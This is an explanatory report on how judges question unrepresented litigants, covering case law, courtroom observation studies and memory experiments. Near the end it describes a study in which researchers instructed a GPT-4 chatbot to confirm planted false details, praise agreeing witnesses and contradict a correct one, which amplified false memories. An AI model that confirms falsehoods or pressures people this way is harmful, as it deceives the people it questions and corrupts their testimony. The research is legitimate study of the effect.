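Questions like this are the hardest to defend because they help a party fill in a missing element of the claim. If the judge had said nothing, the landlord would have paid a dollar or less. But "What was the stove worth before the leak?" raises the topic without suggesting a figure, so the tenant still has to supply one. An honest answer about an old stove might have disappointed the tenant, and the landlord's lawyer could challenge the tenant's answer.

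Asking the question at the original hearing would have taken a minute and would probably have been more neutral than holding a new one. The new hearing gave the tenant notice and time to settle on a figure with the $1,500 limit in mind.

*Webster* has limited force as a precedent because it comes from a city court applying a special law for small claims. Gray cites a similar 1955 California appeals decision, under which a judge should point out gaps in the evidence that are likely to keep the case from being decided on its merits. The duty Klinger describes also covers only claims the person has already made. If the tenant with the broken heater argues that the landlord should have fixed it, Klinger's reasoning supports asking whom she told and when. It does not require the judge to bring up the heater if she says only that she fell behind on the rent.

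A Washington appeals court reached the opposite result in a juvenile case, which the law firm Blair Kim describes on its blog. The defense objected that the prosecution had not laid a foundation for some of its evidence, meaning it had not established the facts needed to admit it. The judge then asked the prosecution's witnesses for those facts, admitted the evidence and found the juvenile guilty. The appeals court held that the judge had relieved the State of its burden and become an advocate, and it ordered a new trial.

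These questions may have been worded as neutrally as Klinger's would have been. But the State had a trained lawyer who should have known what to ask, while the tenant's mistake came from not knowing the law. An accused person is also entitled to make the State prove its case. Gray thinks judges may also clarify a represented party's evidence if the lawyer presents it badly, but the Washington decision suggests that this help must stop well short of rescuing the prosecution.

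### When the judge must ask

Klinger supported the new hearing by noting that administrative law judges, who decide cases inside government agencies, often require more evidence after a hearing. These judges take the most active role in Social Security hearings. In *Sims v. Apfel* (2000), four Supreme Court justices described those hearings as inquisitorial because the judge must develop the arguments both for and against benefits. The agency doesn't normally send a lawyer, so a judge who questions a claimant closely is not taking sides against anyone in the room.

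Immigration court is a better comparison for an eviction hearing, because a government lawyer argues against the person facing deportation. Federal law still requires immigration judges to question that person, and several federal appeals courts have held that judges must take particular care to develop the record when the person has no lawyer. Judges in either system can be reversed for asking too little, a risk that ordinary civil judges rarely face.

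Zorza (2004), in *The Disconnect Between the Requirements of Judicial Neutrality*, argues that courts confuse neutrality with passivity. A judge can be active and still neutral, and a judge's passivity can lead to an unfair result. Most rulings on ordinary civil and criminal trials concern only active judges who were allegedly not neutral.

### How questions go wrong

Courts don't set a maximum number of questions. According to Gray, questioning is likely to be improper only if a judge questions like an advocate, ridicules or disparages a witness, or asks about matters that have little to do with the case. Judges have more latitude when there is no jury, but Michigan Courts' *Questions or Comments by Judge* warns that a judgment may still be overturned if the questions were "intimidating, argumentative, prejudicial, unfair, or partial".

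The clearest examples of judges acting as advocates come from criminal trials in which the defendant had a lawyer. *Williams v. United States* (1937) criticizes a judge who took over from able lawyers, questioned one witness for about 64 pages of transcript, and asked leading questions that the prosecutor could not have asked. *New trial ordered after Queens judge helped prosecutors, appellate court rules* (Queens Eagle, January 2026) describes a New York case in which the judge asked 461 questions, some of them leading, and commented on the testimony. The appeals court ordered a new trial because he left the impression that he believed the prosecution's witnesses.

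An Illinois court, by contrast, upheld extensive questioning of a case worker in a child welfare case. According to the Illinois State Bar Association, the court found the questions neutral, open-ended and meant to bring out more information. This and the Queens ruling suggest that the wording and direction of the questions matter more than their number.

It is harder to tell whether a judge is favoring one side when only one side needs help. The law firm Severson summarizes a California case in which a woman without a lawyer sought a restraining order against her former husband, who had a lawyer. The judge asked her broad, open questions about the incidents behind her request and let her describe one that was not in her petition. The judge also suggested that the husband's lawyer stop asking his client leading questions, so that the court could hear more from the husband. The appeals court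 found no violation of the husband's rights. The judge helped the two sides differently, but both times in order to hear the person's account in their own words.

A judge's questions can reveal an opinion even when the judge isn't helping anyone. The California Commission on Judicial Performance's *Judicial Misconduct Involving Self Represented Litigants* (2024) describes a judge who doubted that a defendant representing himself had written his own motion and repeatedly said so while questioning him about it. After that, the defendant could hardly have taken the next question as a neutral request for information.

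The same commission considered a worse example in its 1999 decision on Judge Howard Broadman. A 15-year-old girl, called as a witness by her mother's lawyer, had refused to obey Broadman's order to live with her father. Broadman told her she didn't act as if she believed in the rule of law and asked "why I should believe a single word you say". When she asked what his question was, he asked her to help him resolve his dilemma. The commission called the questions argumentative and said he seemed intent on asking things she couldn't answer. The girl was a witness, not an unrepresented party, but an unrepresented party would have even less protection, with no lawyer to object to such questions as the mother's lawyer did.

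Judges can also narrow what a person says to keep it relevant, though how much this helps depends on how well they judge relevance. In *Oko v. Rogers* (1984), which Gray summarizes, a patient sued a surgeon, who represented himself and won before a jury. The judge had guided him through parts of his testimony to avoid a long narrative on irrelevant matters. The Illinois Appellate Court found no evidence that the judge had run the surgeon's case for him or been partial.

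### Questions in place of a trial

Broadman's other offense shows that even fair questions can't replace a trial. Genice King, who had no lawyer, claimed that the owner of a house had agreed to transfer it to her before he died. At the 1996 trial, Broadman asked each side what the case was about, then questioned King and the opposing party in turn without putting anyone under oath. He asked whether they had anything to add, said he would decide the case, and told the opposing lawyer to draft the judgment, which went against King.

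That lawyer, in his first trial, had come ready to cross-examine King and call witnesses. Afterwards, he wasn't sure what kind of proceeding it had been. The commission voted nine to one that Broadman had committed willful misconduct. It found that asking whether the parties had anything to add was no substitute for letting them present evidence and cross-examine. Gray points out that Broadman was trying to be efficient, not to help King, and that nobody who favors more active judges recommends what he did.

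A judge can question an unrepresented party first without these faults. At a 2024 hearing described in the California Court of Appeal's *Manuel Q. v. Bowman* (2025), the judge had both parties sworn in and explained that the court would question Manuel, who had no lawyer, about what had happened. The other side's lawyer could then cross-examine him, and Manuel would get the same chance to question the other side's witness.

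### What a transcript leaves out

Appeals courts usually have only a written record, so they can't hear a judge's tone, which can change the meaning of a question. In January 2025, Jeremiah Baldwin, who owed $29,593.38 in child support, appeared without a lawyer at a Zoom hearing before an Ohio judge. She first asked what he wanted from the court. He said he wanted confirmation that the court no longer had power over the case, then said he got confused when nervous, and then said he wanted a review. She asked whether he meant the total or the monthly payment. "I guess both," he said. She explained that the total could not change, and asked what he could pay and whether his neurologist could confirm that he was unable to work.

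This sequence moves from an open question to single facts, much as bench guides recommend. But the judge also remarked that the authorities could have charged Baldwin with a felony for not paying. He argued on appeal that she had threatened him and had argued the other side's case. Smith (2026), in *Baldwin v. Baldwin*, rejected this, noting that a "cold record" limits an appeals court's review. In the transcript the remark reads like an observation, and Baldwin replies that he had wondered why they hadn't charged him, but it could have been a threat if she said it sternly and he was nervous. Some of his words were also indiscernible because of poor audio, and the court removed the "uhs" and "ums" when it printed the exchange.

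Recordings can settle such arguments. The California Commission on Judicial Performance's *Decision and Order Imposing Public Admonishment* (2026) concerns Judge Thomas Griego, who heard a small-claims case over a traffic accident. The plaintiff, Amy Guo, spoke accented English and had no lawyer. Griego asked whether she was a lawyer, "yes or no", and later demanded a yes-or-no answer on whether any code section prevented him from transferring her case. She began to say yes, changed her answer to no and asked him to repeat the question.

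Griego said he had interrupted her to get her back on point. The commission listened to the recording and agreed that she sometimes spoke over him or misunderstood. But it also heard "immediate frustration and impatience" from him, and heard him interrupt her while she seemed to be sincerely trying to answer. His yes-or-no question didn't suggest either answer, but it called for legal knowledge she didn't have, and his manner made it harder for her to say so. Another judge later awarded her $530.56.

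The cases that reach a higher court are also unrepresentative. An appeal over a few hundred dollars seldom makes financial sense, and parties without lawyers may not have objected in time. Many of the rulings that praise judges for helping come from appeals by unrepresented people who wanted more help. Gray notes that the higher court's approval in such a case is not a holding that the help was required, or even permitted. Questions a judge did not ask are the hardest to review, because an appeals court may see nothing in the record to suggest that anything is missing.

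## What observers saw judges ask in court

Few hearings with unrepresented parties reach an appeals court, so researchers have to sit in courtrooms to learn how judges usually question people. Carpenter and colleagues observed hearings for about 200 hours in three parts of the United States. They took verbatim notes on 357 hearings in which at least one side had no lawyer, all concerning protective orders against alleged abusers or stalkers.

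The judges asked many questions, but mostly to confirm what they had read in the petition. The defendants had filed nothing, and the judges usually gave them one vague invitation to speak.

### Three places that should have differed

The researchers chose protective orders because the law on them varies little between states, so legal differences could hardly explain differences between judges. The main question is usually whether the defendant harmed or threatened the petitioner, and most of the evidence is live testimony. They picked three places, which they gave invented names, that differ in how much judges are encouraged to help people without lawyers.

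| Place | Setting | Ethics rules on helping | Training on such cases | Judges observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centerville | Large, prosperous coastal city | Encourage it | Regular | 5 |
| Townville | Small, poor coastal city | Permit it | Regular | 4 |
| Plainville | Midsize city in the middle of the country | Permit it | None | 2 |

Centerville's case law goes further and requires judges to ask questions in some cases, so that all the material facts come out. The researchers expected judges there to help the most and judges in Plainville to help the least.

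Observers watched every judge who was handling these cases at the time, so the results don't depend on which judges volunteered. The interviews are weaker evidence because only four judges gave one, two in Centerville and two in Plainville. Townville's administrative judge told the other judges there not to give official interviews.

The team counted a hearing whenever a judge called a case and dealt with at least one party. Some of the 357 hearings took less than a minute, for instance when nobody had yet delivered the papers to the defendant, so the number with real testimony must be smaller.

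The researchers had planned to record all fact-finding questions under one heading, "eliciting". In court they saw judges doing two very different things under that heading, so they split it into leading and non-leading questions. Under the original scheme, a judge who asked a petitioner twenty leading questions would have looked like a model of active judging, even if the petitioner had only answered yes.

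The split is still rough. Some of the questions the researchers quote as examples of tight control, such as "Were there marks on your neck?", are closed but don't favor either answer. Two categories also can't account for a judge whose questions are all neutral but all about one side's topics.

### Questions taken from the petition

The judge usually began with a fairly open question, often mentioning a date or event from the petition. The petitioner got a sentence or two before the judge moved to narrower questions, many of them leading, and cut off whatever seemed irrelevant.

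In one Plainville hearing, the judge read the family relationship, the place and the date from the petition and said, "Tell me why you need a protective order." The petitioner answered that on July 25 her aunt had phoned and told her that the petitioner would end up in the hospital and the aunt in jail. A coworker had heard it. The judge asked whether the aunt used to yell at her every morning, then whether she believed the threat and felt unsafe, and turned to the coworker without waiting for an answer.

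The petitioner's own few words were good evidence, with a date, a threat and a witness. Her fear probably mattered too, but the judge mentioned it, not her. Asking "How did you feel after that call?" would have taken no longer and would have let her answer in her own words.

Working from the petition has some merit. The petitioner has already made these claims in writing, so a judge who reads out a date is reminding her of her own account. The judge can also check her answers against it. In Townville, a petitioner said yes when the judge asked about earlier violence, and the judge pointed out that the petition said there was no history of it.

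Most petitioners had help from a domestic violence agency, and all of them used court forms with checkboxes and definitions of legal terms. Some of the wording therefore wasn't theirs, and a judge who reads it back can't learn what they would have said unprompted. One Plainville judge recited the basic facts and asked, "Is everything in this petition true and correct?" A yes to that question adds little to the information already in the petition.

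Leading questions didn't always push toward granting an order. A Townville judge asked one petitioner, "He didn't really beat you up, did he?" Another judge, hearing that there had been no marks on a petitioner's neck, asked, "She just grabbed you by the neck and pushed you?" The words "really" and "just" make the violence sound less serious. In Plainville, a judge reading a petition asked whether everything had happened in front of the children. "They were upstairs," the petitioner said. "But they were present in the house and probably heard?" the judge asked. After she corrected the judge, the judge asked about a weaker version of the same point, which invited her to guess.

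Correcting a judge helps only if the judge takes in the correction. In Centerville, a father complained that his son's mother was not bringing the boy to the agreed exchange point. She said she had been told she didn't have to if the father didn't text. He offered to show the texts on his phone, but the judge refused to look. "So, you're telling me he doesn't text you," the judge said to her. "Certain days he does text me," she replied. Her answer supported the father's side, but the judge denied his motion without asking the obvious next question, which was what she had done on those days.

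### "Anything you want to tell me?"

After the petitioner's testimony, most judges asked the defendant one short question. In Townville it was "Anything you want to tell me?" and in Plainville "What do you need to tell me?" A Centerville judge invited a defendant to question the other side or "tell your side of the story".

The wording of these questions is nearly faultless, but it gives the defendant no guidance on what to say. A petitioner who hears "What occurred May 7 at 10:00 p.m." knows which evening the judge cares about, while the defendant has to work out alone which allegations matter in law, whether to deny or explain them, and whether to mention that a neighbor was there. A judge who asks "What do you need to tell me?" is assuming that he already knows. The researchers did not see any judge explain what defenses there might be.

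An open question therefore worked differently for the two sides. The form and the agency had sorted the petitioner's story into legally useful pieces before the hearing, so she could answer a broad question reasonably well. Nobody had done this for the defendant. The tenant with the broken heater would be in his position. Once the landlord's lawyer has shown that the rent is unpaid, the tenant may well answer "Anything you want to tell me?" with an apology instead of mentioning the heater.

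A judge can help without leading by naming the topic, making clear whose claim it is, and leaving the answer open. For example, a judge could say to a tenant, "The landlord says you didn't pay the December rent. What happened that month?" To a defendant in a protective-order case, the judge could say, "She says you came to the house on May 7 and kicked in the door. What happened that night?" One Centerville judge came close to this with a petitioner. The judge asked for "the factual predicate for the relief you seek", then asked in plainer words what happened and when, how it affected her, and what she wanted the court to do. A defendant could answer most of those questions too.

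A vague question like "Anything you want to tell me?" has the advantage of leaving a defendant free to say little. A defendant accused of abuse may also face criminal charges over the same evening, and detailed questions from a judge could lead him to admit to a crime without a lawyer present. But he can choose to say little for this reason only if he knows about the risk, and the researchers did not see judges warn defendants about it.

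### Time, relevance and confidence

Questioning hardly differed among the three places. One of the harshest exchanges took place in Centerville, which had the most supportive rules. A judge asked a jailed defendant whether he opposed a continuance (a postponement), and the defendant said he wasn't sure what "oppose" meant. The judge asked whether he was seriously saying he didn't know the word, and the defendant apologized. In an interview, the same judge said people without lawyers are too embarrassed to ask what a word means.

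Training did seem to affect the speeches judges gave to open a court session. Each Townville judge used a version of a statement supplied in initial training. Judges can memorize a speech, but a good follow-up question depends on what the person has just said.

Eleven judges are too few to rule out modest differences between places, and the researchers mostly describe how common a behavior was with words such as "consistently" instead of counts. Still, if rules and training changed questioning as much as reformers hope, observing five judges in Centerville should have been enough to notice the change.

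In the interviews, the judges mentioned pressure to get through their cases. Courts scheduled dozens of protective-order cases for a single morning. Centerville judges received monthly statistics on how many trials each had held, but none of the judges got regular feedback on how they treated people without lawyers. Giving each side two more minutes in ten contested cases would add forty minutes to a morning. But a better question to the defendant takes no longer to ask than "Anything you want to tell me?"

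One Plainville judge also raised relevance, saying that hearings used to "take forever" when judges let people tell their stories, because people wanted to talk about how the other person had treated them or stolen their money. The judge was sure that reading the petition and asking questions would bring out the facts. A judge who cuts a story short never hears the rest of it, so hearings are unlikely to weaken this confidence.

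None of the four judges seemed to think they were being unhelpful. The Plainville judge admitted bending the rules for people without lawyers more than was proper, and a Centerville judge found it hard "just to be the referee". Carpenter and colleagues think vague ethics rules leave judges unsure how far they may go, so they rely on what they learned as lawyers.

In an informal National Judicial College poll of 567 judges, which IAALS reported in September 2023, 39% felt entirely comfortable with self-represented litigants and 47% mostly comfortable. According to a note reprinted by YubaNet, the college emails a one-question survey to more than 12,000 former students each month and doesn't regard the results as conclusive research. If this poll was one of those surveys, fewer than one in twenty recipients answered. A judge may also feel very comfortable while keeping tight control of testimony.

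### Fifteen hearings in courts with a good reputation

Some judges let people tell their stories without losing control of the schedule. The Self-Represented Litigation Network's *Effectiveness of Courtroom Communication in Hearings Involving Two Self-Represented Litigants* (2008) describes 15 short family-law hearings in four courts that were among the national leaders in serving people without lawyers. Researchers filmed each hearing, then showed the film to the judge and each party separately and asked what they had understood.

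The judges usually let each side speak first, then divided the hearing into topics and moved back and forth between the parties on each one. People who got to make an opening statement tended not to abuse it. When somebody had said enough on a point, the judge summarized it, asked whether the summary was right, and turned to the other side. Asking helps because a summary can lead the speaker, as the Centerville judge's remark about texting did.

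A typical opening question, after the judge had mentioned reading the petition, was "Is there anything that you want to add?" On its own this is as bare as the question defendants got in Townville, but these judges often began by saying what they had to decide, and the parties had all been to court about the case before. The judges also worded their last question carefully, asking whether there was anything "that you have not already said that I need to hear" rather than whether the parties would like to say anything else. In the filmed hearings this was only a courtesy, but judges told the researchers that it occasionally brings out something important that a nervous person forgot.

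The average score for communication was 8.7 out of 10. One researcher, a lawyer, listed the legal issues in each hearing and rated how well each participant had expressed and understood them. Another lawyer might have scored the hearings differently. Greacen, a court consultant whose firm ran the study, and Juhas, a Los Angeles family judge, later presented the average in a webinar as a comprehension score (Greacen and Juhas, 2021), which makes it sound like a test result.

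The sample was also favorable. The judges were volunteers, often nominated by their supervisors. About half the parties declined to take part, and because both parties to a hearing had to agree, the researchers filmed only about a quarter of the eligible cases. So these hearings show that a judge can question people patiently and finish on time, but not how often it happens.

In 42 of 66 comparisons, the judges rated the people in these hearings more highly than they rated unrepresented people in general. The researchers suspect that judges remember their worst cases most clearly. If so, the Plainville judge's memory of very long hearings may not reflect the typical hearing. Alternatively, the parties who agreed to be filmed may have been more capable than most.

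Greacen and Juhas also asked whether protective-order cases are unusual. In many of them, a judge has already issued a temporary order without hearing the defendant, who comes to court stigmatized. Judges may therefore be less patient with these defendants than with tenants. But Carpenter and colleagues point out that in eviction and debt cases, too, usually only the side that brings the case files anything. They also argue that courts had worked harder to improve protective-order cases than eviction cases, so there is little reason to expect better questioning in eviction court.

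### Stories about people

Whether a detail seems irrelevant depends partly on what a person thinks the dispute is about. John Conley and William O'Barr studied small-claims cases in six places for their 1990 book *Rules Versus Relationships*. They interviewed plaintiffs at filing, recorded the hearings, and interviewed the plaintiffs again about a month later. According to the Self-Represented Litigation Network's summary of the book, they concluded that litigants and judges see legal disputes mainly in terms of either rules or relationships.

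People who complain about how someone treated them are talking about a relationship, while the judge may be waiting for a date and a broken rule. But the same sentence often contains both the relationship and the facts the judge needs. A tenant might say that she has always got on well with the caretaker, who promised on the stairs to pass on her complaint about the heater. A judge who interrupts before she mentions the promise may miss that evidence.

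*Active Judging and Access to Justice* (Carpenter, 2017) cites Barbara Bezdek's 1992 study of tenants in a Baltimore housing court, where judges rarely asked the questions needed to establish whether a party had met the burden of proof (the duty to prove a claim). The judges in the protective-order hearings asked many questions but controlled the answers, which could also keep a party's story from being heard.

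### When answering hurts

Carpenter's own study consists of interviews with twelve judges at an administrative court in Washington, D.C., which hears appeals over unemployment benefits. In those cases, 82% of workers and 58% of employers had no representative. All twelve judges said they had a duty to draw out the facts. Some put the legal issue into the question, as in "Do you enforce the rule consistently?" Others avoided pointing to it. An employer who hears that question learns that consistency matters and has a good reason to say yes. It would be harder to tailor an answer to "What happened the last time somebody broke this rule?"

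These judges seem to vary more than the eleven judges whom observers watched in the protective-order courts. One possible reason is that interviews record what judges believe they do. Several judges in the filmed hearings saw from the recording that they had skipped a step they thought they took in every case. But the Washington judges also heard one another's recordings, because each quarter the court picked twenty hearings at random for them to grade against 31 criteria. Eight of the twelve said they had learned from this. The judges were most consistent in their opening explanations, for which the US Department of Labor supplies a list of points to cover. This resembles what observers saw in Townville.

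Shannon Portillo observed 45 hearings in the same court. Carpenter reports that the judges asked questions to bring out testimony when neither side had a representative but became more passive when one side did. If that is right, unrepresented people got less help from judges when they faced a represented opponent, which is when they needed it most. But Carpenter warns that it is hard to tell from the published observations exactly what the judges did in those unequal cases.

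She also doubts that drawing out facts is neutral. In these appeals, the employer has to prove that the worker doesn't qualify for benefits, and a worker who testifies may supply the missing proof. In one case the employer didn't turn up, so the worker could have won without testifying. But the judge explained the burden of proof confusingly, she testified, and her testimony lost her the case. The appeals court found that the judge's explanation had harmed her. Most of the judges Carpenter interviewed therefore wait until the employer has presented enough evidence to win before they question the worker.

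The same applies to an eviction hearing. If the judge first asks the tenant "Did you pay the December rent?", a truthful answer may prove the landlord's case before his lawyer has offered any evidence. It would be fairer to hear the landlord's proof first and then ask the tenant what happened. Hearing the landlord's proof first gives her less protection than a worker gets, because a landlord with a lawyer can usually prove unpaid rent without her help.

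### Facts the judge never heard

None of the studies described here measured whether different questions would have changed the facts that judges found. Observers know only what people said in the courtroom, not the facts behind each case, so Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how often judges missed something critical. Interviews with judges have the same limitation, because judges can't report facts that never came up.

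In one of the filmed hearings, a mother sat smiling while the father spoke. The judge watched her for signs of disagreement but didn't ask whether she agreed, which would have taken a few seconds. Seeing no signs, the judge concluded that the father was probably telling the truth. In an interview afterwards, the mother told researchers from the Self-Represented Litigation Network that she strongly disagreed with him but hadn't wanted to waste the court's time on a side issue.

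In another hearing, a judge asked a mother whether she would agree to share legal custody, an issue nobody had formally asked the court to decide that day. She agreed, and the judge ordered it. She later told the researchers that she was strongly opposed but felt she had no choice because the judge expected her to say yes. As the researchers describe it, the question was an ordinary request for consent. To learn her real view, the judge would have needed to tell her first that she could refuse and that the court would then leave the matter for another day. Another judge in the study explained this kind of choice to a father, who agreed because he didn't want to come back.

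Parties can't fill the gap entirely, because they may not know which omitted facts mattered. This also limits larger interview studies, such as IAALS's *Cases Without Counsel*, which was based on interviews with 128 people who had represented themselves in family court. The tenant could tell an interviewer that she never got to mention the caretaker, but only if she realized he was worth mentioning.

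In principle, a judge could test this directly by asking defendants "Anything you want to tell me?" on some days and "What happened on the date in the petition?" on others. A lawyer could then interview each defendant and count the relevant facts the judge never heard. The main difficulty would be getting permission. The 2008 researchers met significant resistance even in courts that led the country in serving people without lawyers, and they doubted that other courts would let them in.

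## Experiments on how questions change testimony and memory

Unlike courtroom observers, psychologists can check witnesses' answers. They show people a film, question them about it, and compare their answers with the film. For half a century they have used this method to measure how much the wording of a question changes a witness's report. In the last few years, some have had AI ask the questions.

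### How a question gets into an account

If the judge asks the tenant with the broken heater, "When did the landlord refuse to fix it?", she can answer with a date only by going along with a refusal she never mentioned. She doesn't know why nobody came, and a refusal would explain it. When she tells the story again weeks later, she may remember the refusal along with the cold bedroom and the electric heaters, without realizing that it came from the judge. Psychologists call this confusion about where a memory came from a source monitoring error. They call the overall result, in which misleading information received after an event changes what people report about it, the misinformation effect.

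A question can also change her answer without changing her memory. If she says "early December, I suppose" only because correcting a judge is awkward, she has complied but still remembers what happened. She would answer correctly if somebody asked her an hour later whether the landlord ever actually refused. But if her memory has changed, she will sincerely give the wrong answer to that question too, and cross-examination is much less likely to expose the mistake.

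In a transcript, a person who merely goes along with a question looks the same as one whose memory the question has changed. Experimenters try to tell the two apart by asking again later in neutral words, or by giving people a reason not to give answers they don't believe.

### "Smashed" and "hit"

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of car crashes. After each film, the students described the accident in their own words and then answered specific questions, including how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other. For all but nine students, the researchers replaced "hit" with "smashed into", "collided with", "bumped" or "contacted".

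The average estimate was 40.8 miles per hour with "smashed", 34.0 with "hit" and 31.8 with "contacted". Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, and the students' estimates for these bore little relation to the actual speeds. On average, they estimated 37.7 mph for a 20 mph crash, and 39.7 and 36.1 mph for two 40 mph crashes.

People judge speed badly, so a student wavering between 30 and 40 mph could have been swayed by the verb without remembering the crash any differently. Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment to find out whether the verb also changed what people remembered. They showed 150 students a film with a four-second crash. Fifty were asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other, fifty got the question with "hit", and fifty were not asked about speed. A week later the researchers asked all of them, "Did you see any broken glass?" There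 was none in the film, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of the group not asked about speed.

The question about glass came a week after the question about speed and was neutral, so the students were not simply agreeing with its wording. Higher speed estimates don't fully explain the difference between the groups. Among students who estimated 6 to 10 mph, 27% of the "smashed" group reported glass, against 9% of the "hit" group. Loftus and Palmer concluded that people merge what they saw with what they hear afterward and can no longer tell the two apart.

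That reading is plausible, though a student who remembered only "a bad crash" might have inferred the glass without picturing any. The effect was also limited, since two-thirds of the "smashed" group correctly said they had seen no glass, and about one in eight of the students who were not asked about speed said they had seen some.

In both experiments, the students gave an account in their own words before they were asked the question with the loaded verb. Bench guides recommend this order to judges. Hearing the story first puts on record a version that the questions haven't influenced, but it does not protect later answers from loaded wording.

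The word "the" in a question can imply that the thing asked about exists. *Perceptual Load Affects Eyewitness Accuracy and Susceptibility to Leading Questions* describes an experiment in which people watched a video of a car accident and were then asked about either "a" broken headlight or "the" broken headlight. The rate of false positives was 7% with "a" and 18% with "the." By the same logic, asking the tenant "Did you get the letter about the repairs?" is riskier than asking "Did you get a letter about the repairs?"

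### Testing for compliance

An old objection to this research is that participants work out what the experimenter wants and supply it. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, tested this while repeating a 1978 experiment online. Participants watched a car accident that the researchers created in the video game Grand Theft Auto. In a second session, they read statements by supposed fellow witnesses that described a traffic sign correctly, described it wrongly or left it out. People who read the wrong description were less likely than the others to pick the right sign.

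The researchers then repeated the experiment with four possible signs instead of two and had participants bet points according to their confidence. Anyone who chose the misleading sign just to be agreeable now stood to lose points. The effect shrank but did not disappear, so compliance explains only part of what looks like altered memory in these experiments.

In a third version, participants got the misleading information before the accident instead of after it, and the effect vanished. This fits the idea that later information overwrites or blocks an earlier memory, although Wiechert and colleagues warn that the changed order could have produced the result in some other way. Questions at a hearing always come after the events, as the misleading information did when the effect appeared. However, these participants read statements rather than answering leading questions, and a traffic sign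 is a minor detail.

*Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase* reports two experiments in which witnesses were more suggestible when they met false information repeatedly, in three of four comparisons. It made no difference whether one person supplied the information or several. The tenant might read "refused" in a letter drafted by an assistant, see it again on a court form and hear it from the judge. On this evidence, the risk comes from the repetition, and it would be the same if the judge had said the word three times.

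### Free recall first, narrower questions later

Interviewing methods for police and child protection work are meant to limit this damage by controlling the order of questions. The psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed the best-known method for adults, the cognitive interview, in the 1980s. The interviewer first asks the witness to picture the scene again and report everything, however trivial it seems. The interviewer then asks questions that follow the witness's own account.

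The most extensively tested method for interviewing children is the NICHD protocol, named after the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development. *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the interviewer explains the ground rules, builds rapport and lets the child practice telling a story before they get to the events in question. The interviewer relies mainly on open invitations such as "Tell me everything that happened," followed by cued invitations, which ask for more about something the child has already mentioned. "Who", "when" and "where" questions follow only if the invitations leave something out. Interviewers use yes-or-no questions and lists of options as a last resort and avoid suggestive questions altogether.

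Cued invitations would suit a judge well. A judge could say, "You said the heater broke in November. Tell me more about that." This is narrow enough to keep the tenant on the subject, and it uses only details she has already given.

People who know the method don't always use it. Sun and colleagues cite research in which experienced interviewers moved to narrower questions too early and the gains from training faded quickly once regular feedback stopped.

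Narrower questions can be worth asking because free recall leaves so much out. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, showed 90 adults a one-minute film of a shop robbery. Within ten minutes, a third of them answered a short set of questions from the chatbot, a third answered similar questions from an interviewer in person, and a third gave no account. ChatCharlie followed a fixed protocol based on police guidance, with some open invitations and some closed questions. A week later, one interviewer questioned everybody in depth, first inviting a free account and then asking about details.

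People who had talked to the chatbot got 84% of their details right in the questioning phase, down from 93% in free recall. The extra facts came at the price of a higher error rate. But the price of leaving facts out was also high. Participants who had given no early account reported only 38 correct details on average, out of 111 that the researchers had listed. Those who had answered the chatbot reported 57, and those who had spoken to an interviewer reported 52, with no reliable rise in errors. (Dando and Adam also write that an early interview reduced the number of invented details. Their averages don't support this, since people interviewed in person invented 1.6 details each and people without an early interview 0.7.)

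If the tenant spends ten minutes answering an AI assistant's neutral questions about the heater soon after the notice arrives, she will probably remember more at the hearing. The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit depends on neutral wording, because none of the early questions was misleading. The benefit may come just from recalling the event while the memory was fresh.

A model told to ask open questions may still ask mostly closed ones. Sun and colleagues had 78 children aged six to eight watch short videos of an adult and a child playing a game. University students questioned 38 of the children, and ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, supplied the questions for the other 40. Both had the same written guidelines, which included "always use open questions". Closed questions made up 63% of ChatGPT's total and 58% of the students'. Most of ChatGPT's other questions were who, what or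 when questions, and only one was fully open under the researchers' definition.

Better models have replaced GPT-3.5, so the 63% may be far too high for a current assistant. The students didn't do much better, though, which suggests that people commonly ask closed questions too. ChatGPT asked fewer questions than the students (11 per child against 23) and got about as many distinct correct details (8.5 against 7.5). With either interviewer, the children reported only about a tenth of what was in the videos. The assignment was not fully random, since a child got ChatGPT whenever no student had booked the same time slot.

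Sun and colleagues grouped open questions and "what, when, how" questions together as recommended. Recommended questions brought out an average of 1.58 correct details and 0.18 incorrect ones each, compared with 0.97 and 0.12 for other questions. About 10% of the details were wrong with recommended questions and 11% with the others. The researchers had not expected the error rates to be practically the same. The other questions included suggestive ones, but also some that were merely repetitive, too long or off the subject, and there is less reason to expect errors from those.

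### A chatbot that confirms wrong answers

Dando and Adam's chatbot only collected answers. A language model can also respond to them, and those responses can affect memory. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn, Loftus and colleagues (2024) ran the first experiment on false memories with a language model as the interviewer. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera film of an armed robbery, had them play Pac-Man, and then randomly assigned them to four groups of 50.

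One group took the memory test without any interview. The second filled in an online survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. The third answered the same questions from a chatbot with a fixed script, which the researchers introduced as an AI police chatbot. The fourth answered them from a chatbot running GPT-4, which also commented on each answer. The misleading questions presupposed false details. For example, one question was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

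The memory test then asked participants directly about the false details, including whether they had seen the robbers arrive by car. They answered on a seven-point scale, and any answer on the "yes" side of the midpoint counted as a false memory. A week later, 194 of them took the test again.

| Group | False memories right after (out of 5) | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | 0.54 (10.8%) | 1.02 (20.4%) |
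| Survey | 1.08 (21.6%) | 1.46 (29.2%) |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 (26.8%) | 1.42 (28.4%) |
| GPT-4 chatbot with comments | 1.82 (36.4%) | 1.84 (36.8%) |

Immediately after the interview, the GPT-4 group had more than three times as many false memories as the group without an interview, and 1.7 times as many as the survey group. The scripted chatbot's results did not differ reliably from the survey's, so the chat format had little effect on its own. The GPT-4 chatbot differed from the scripted one in the comments it made.

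Chan and colleagues had told GPT-4 to call an answer consistent with the evidence if it matched the truth or a planted detail. If an answer contradicted them, the chatbot could reply that most people had said something else. When one participant agreed about the security camera, the chatbot called the answer correct, repeated that the robbers had come by car, explained why this might help to catch them and praised the participant's attention to detail. Another participant correctly doubted that any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match its records and that a tattoo would have been easy to miss. In the memory test, this participant reported having seen a tattoo.

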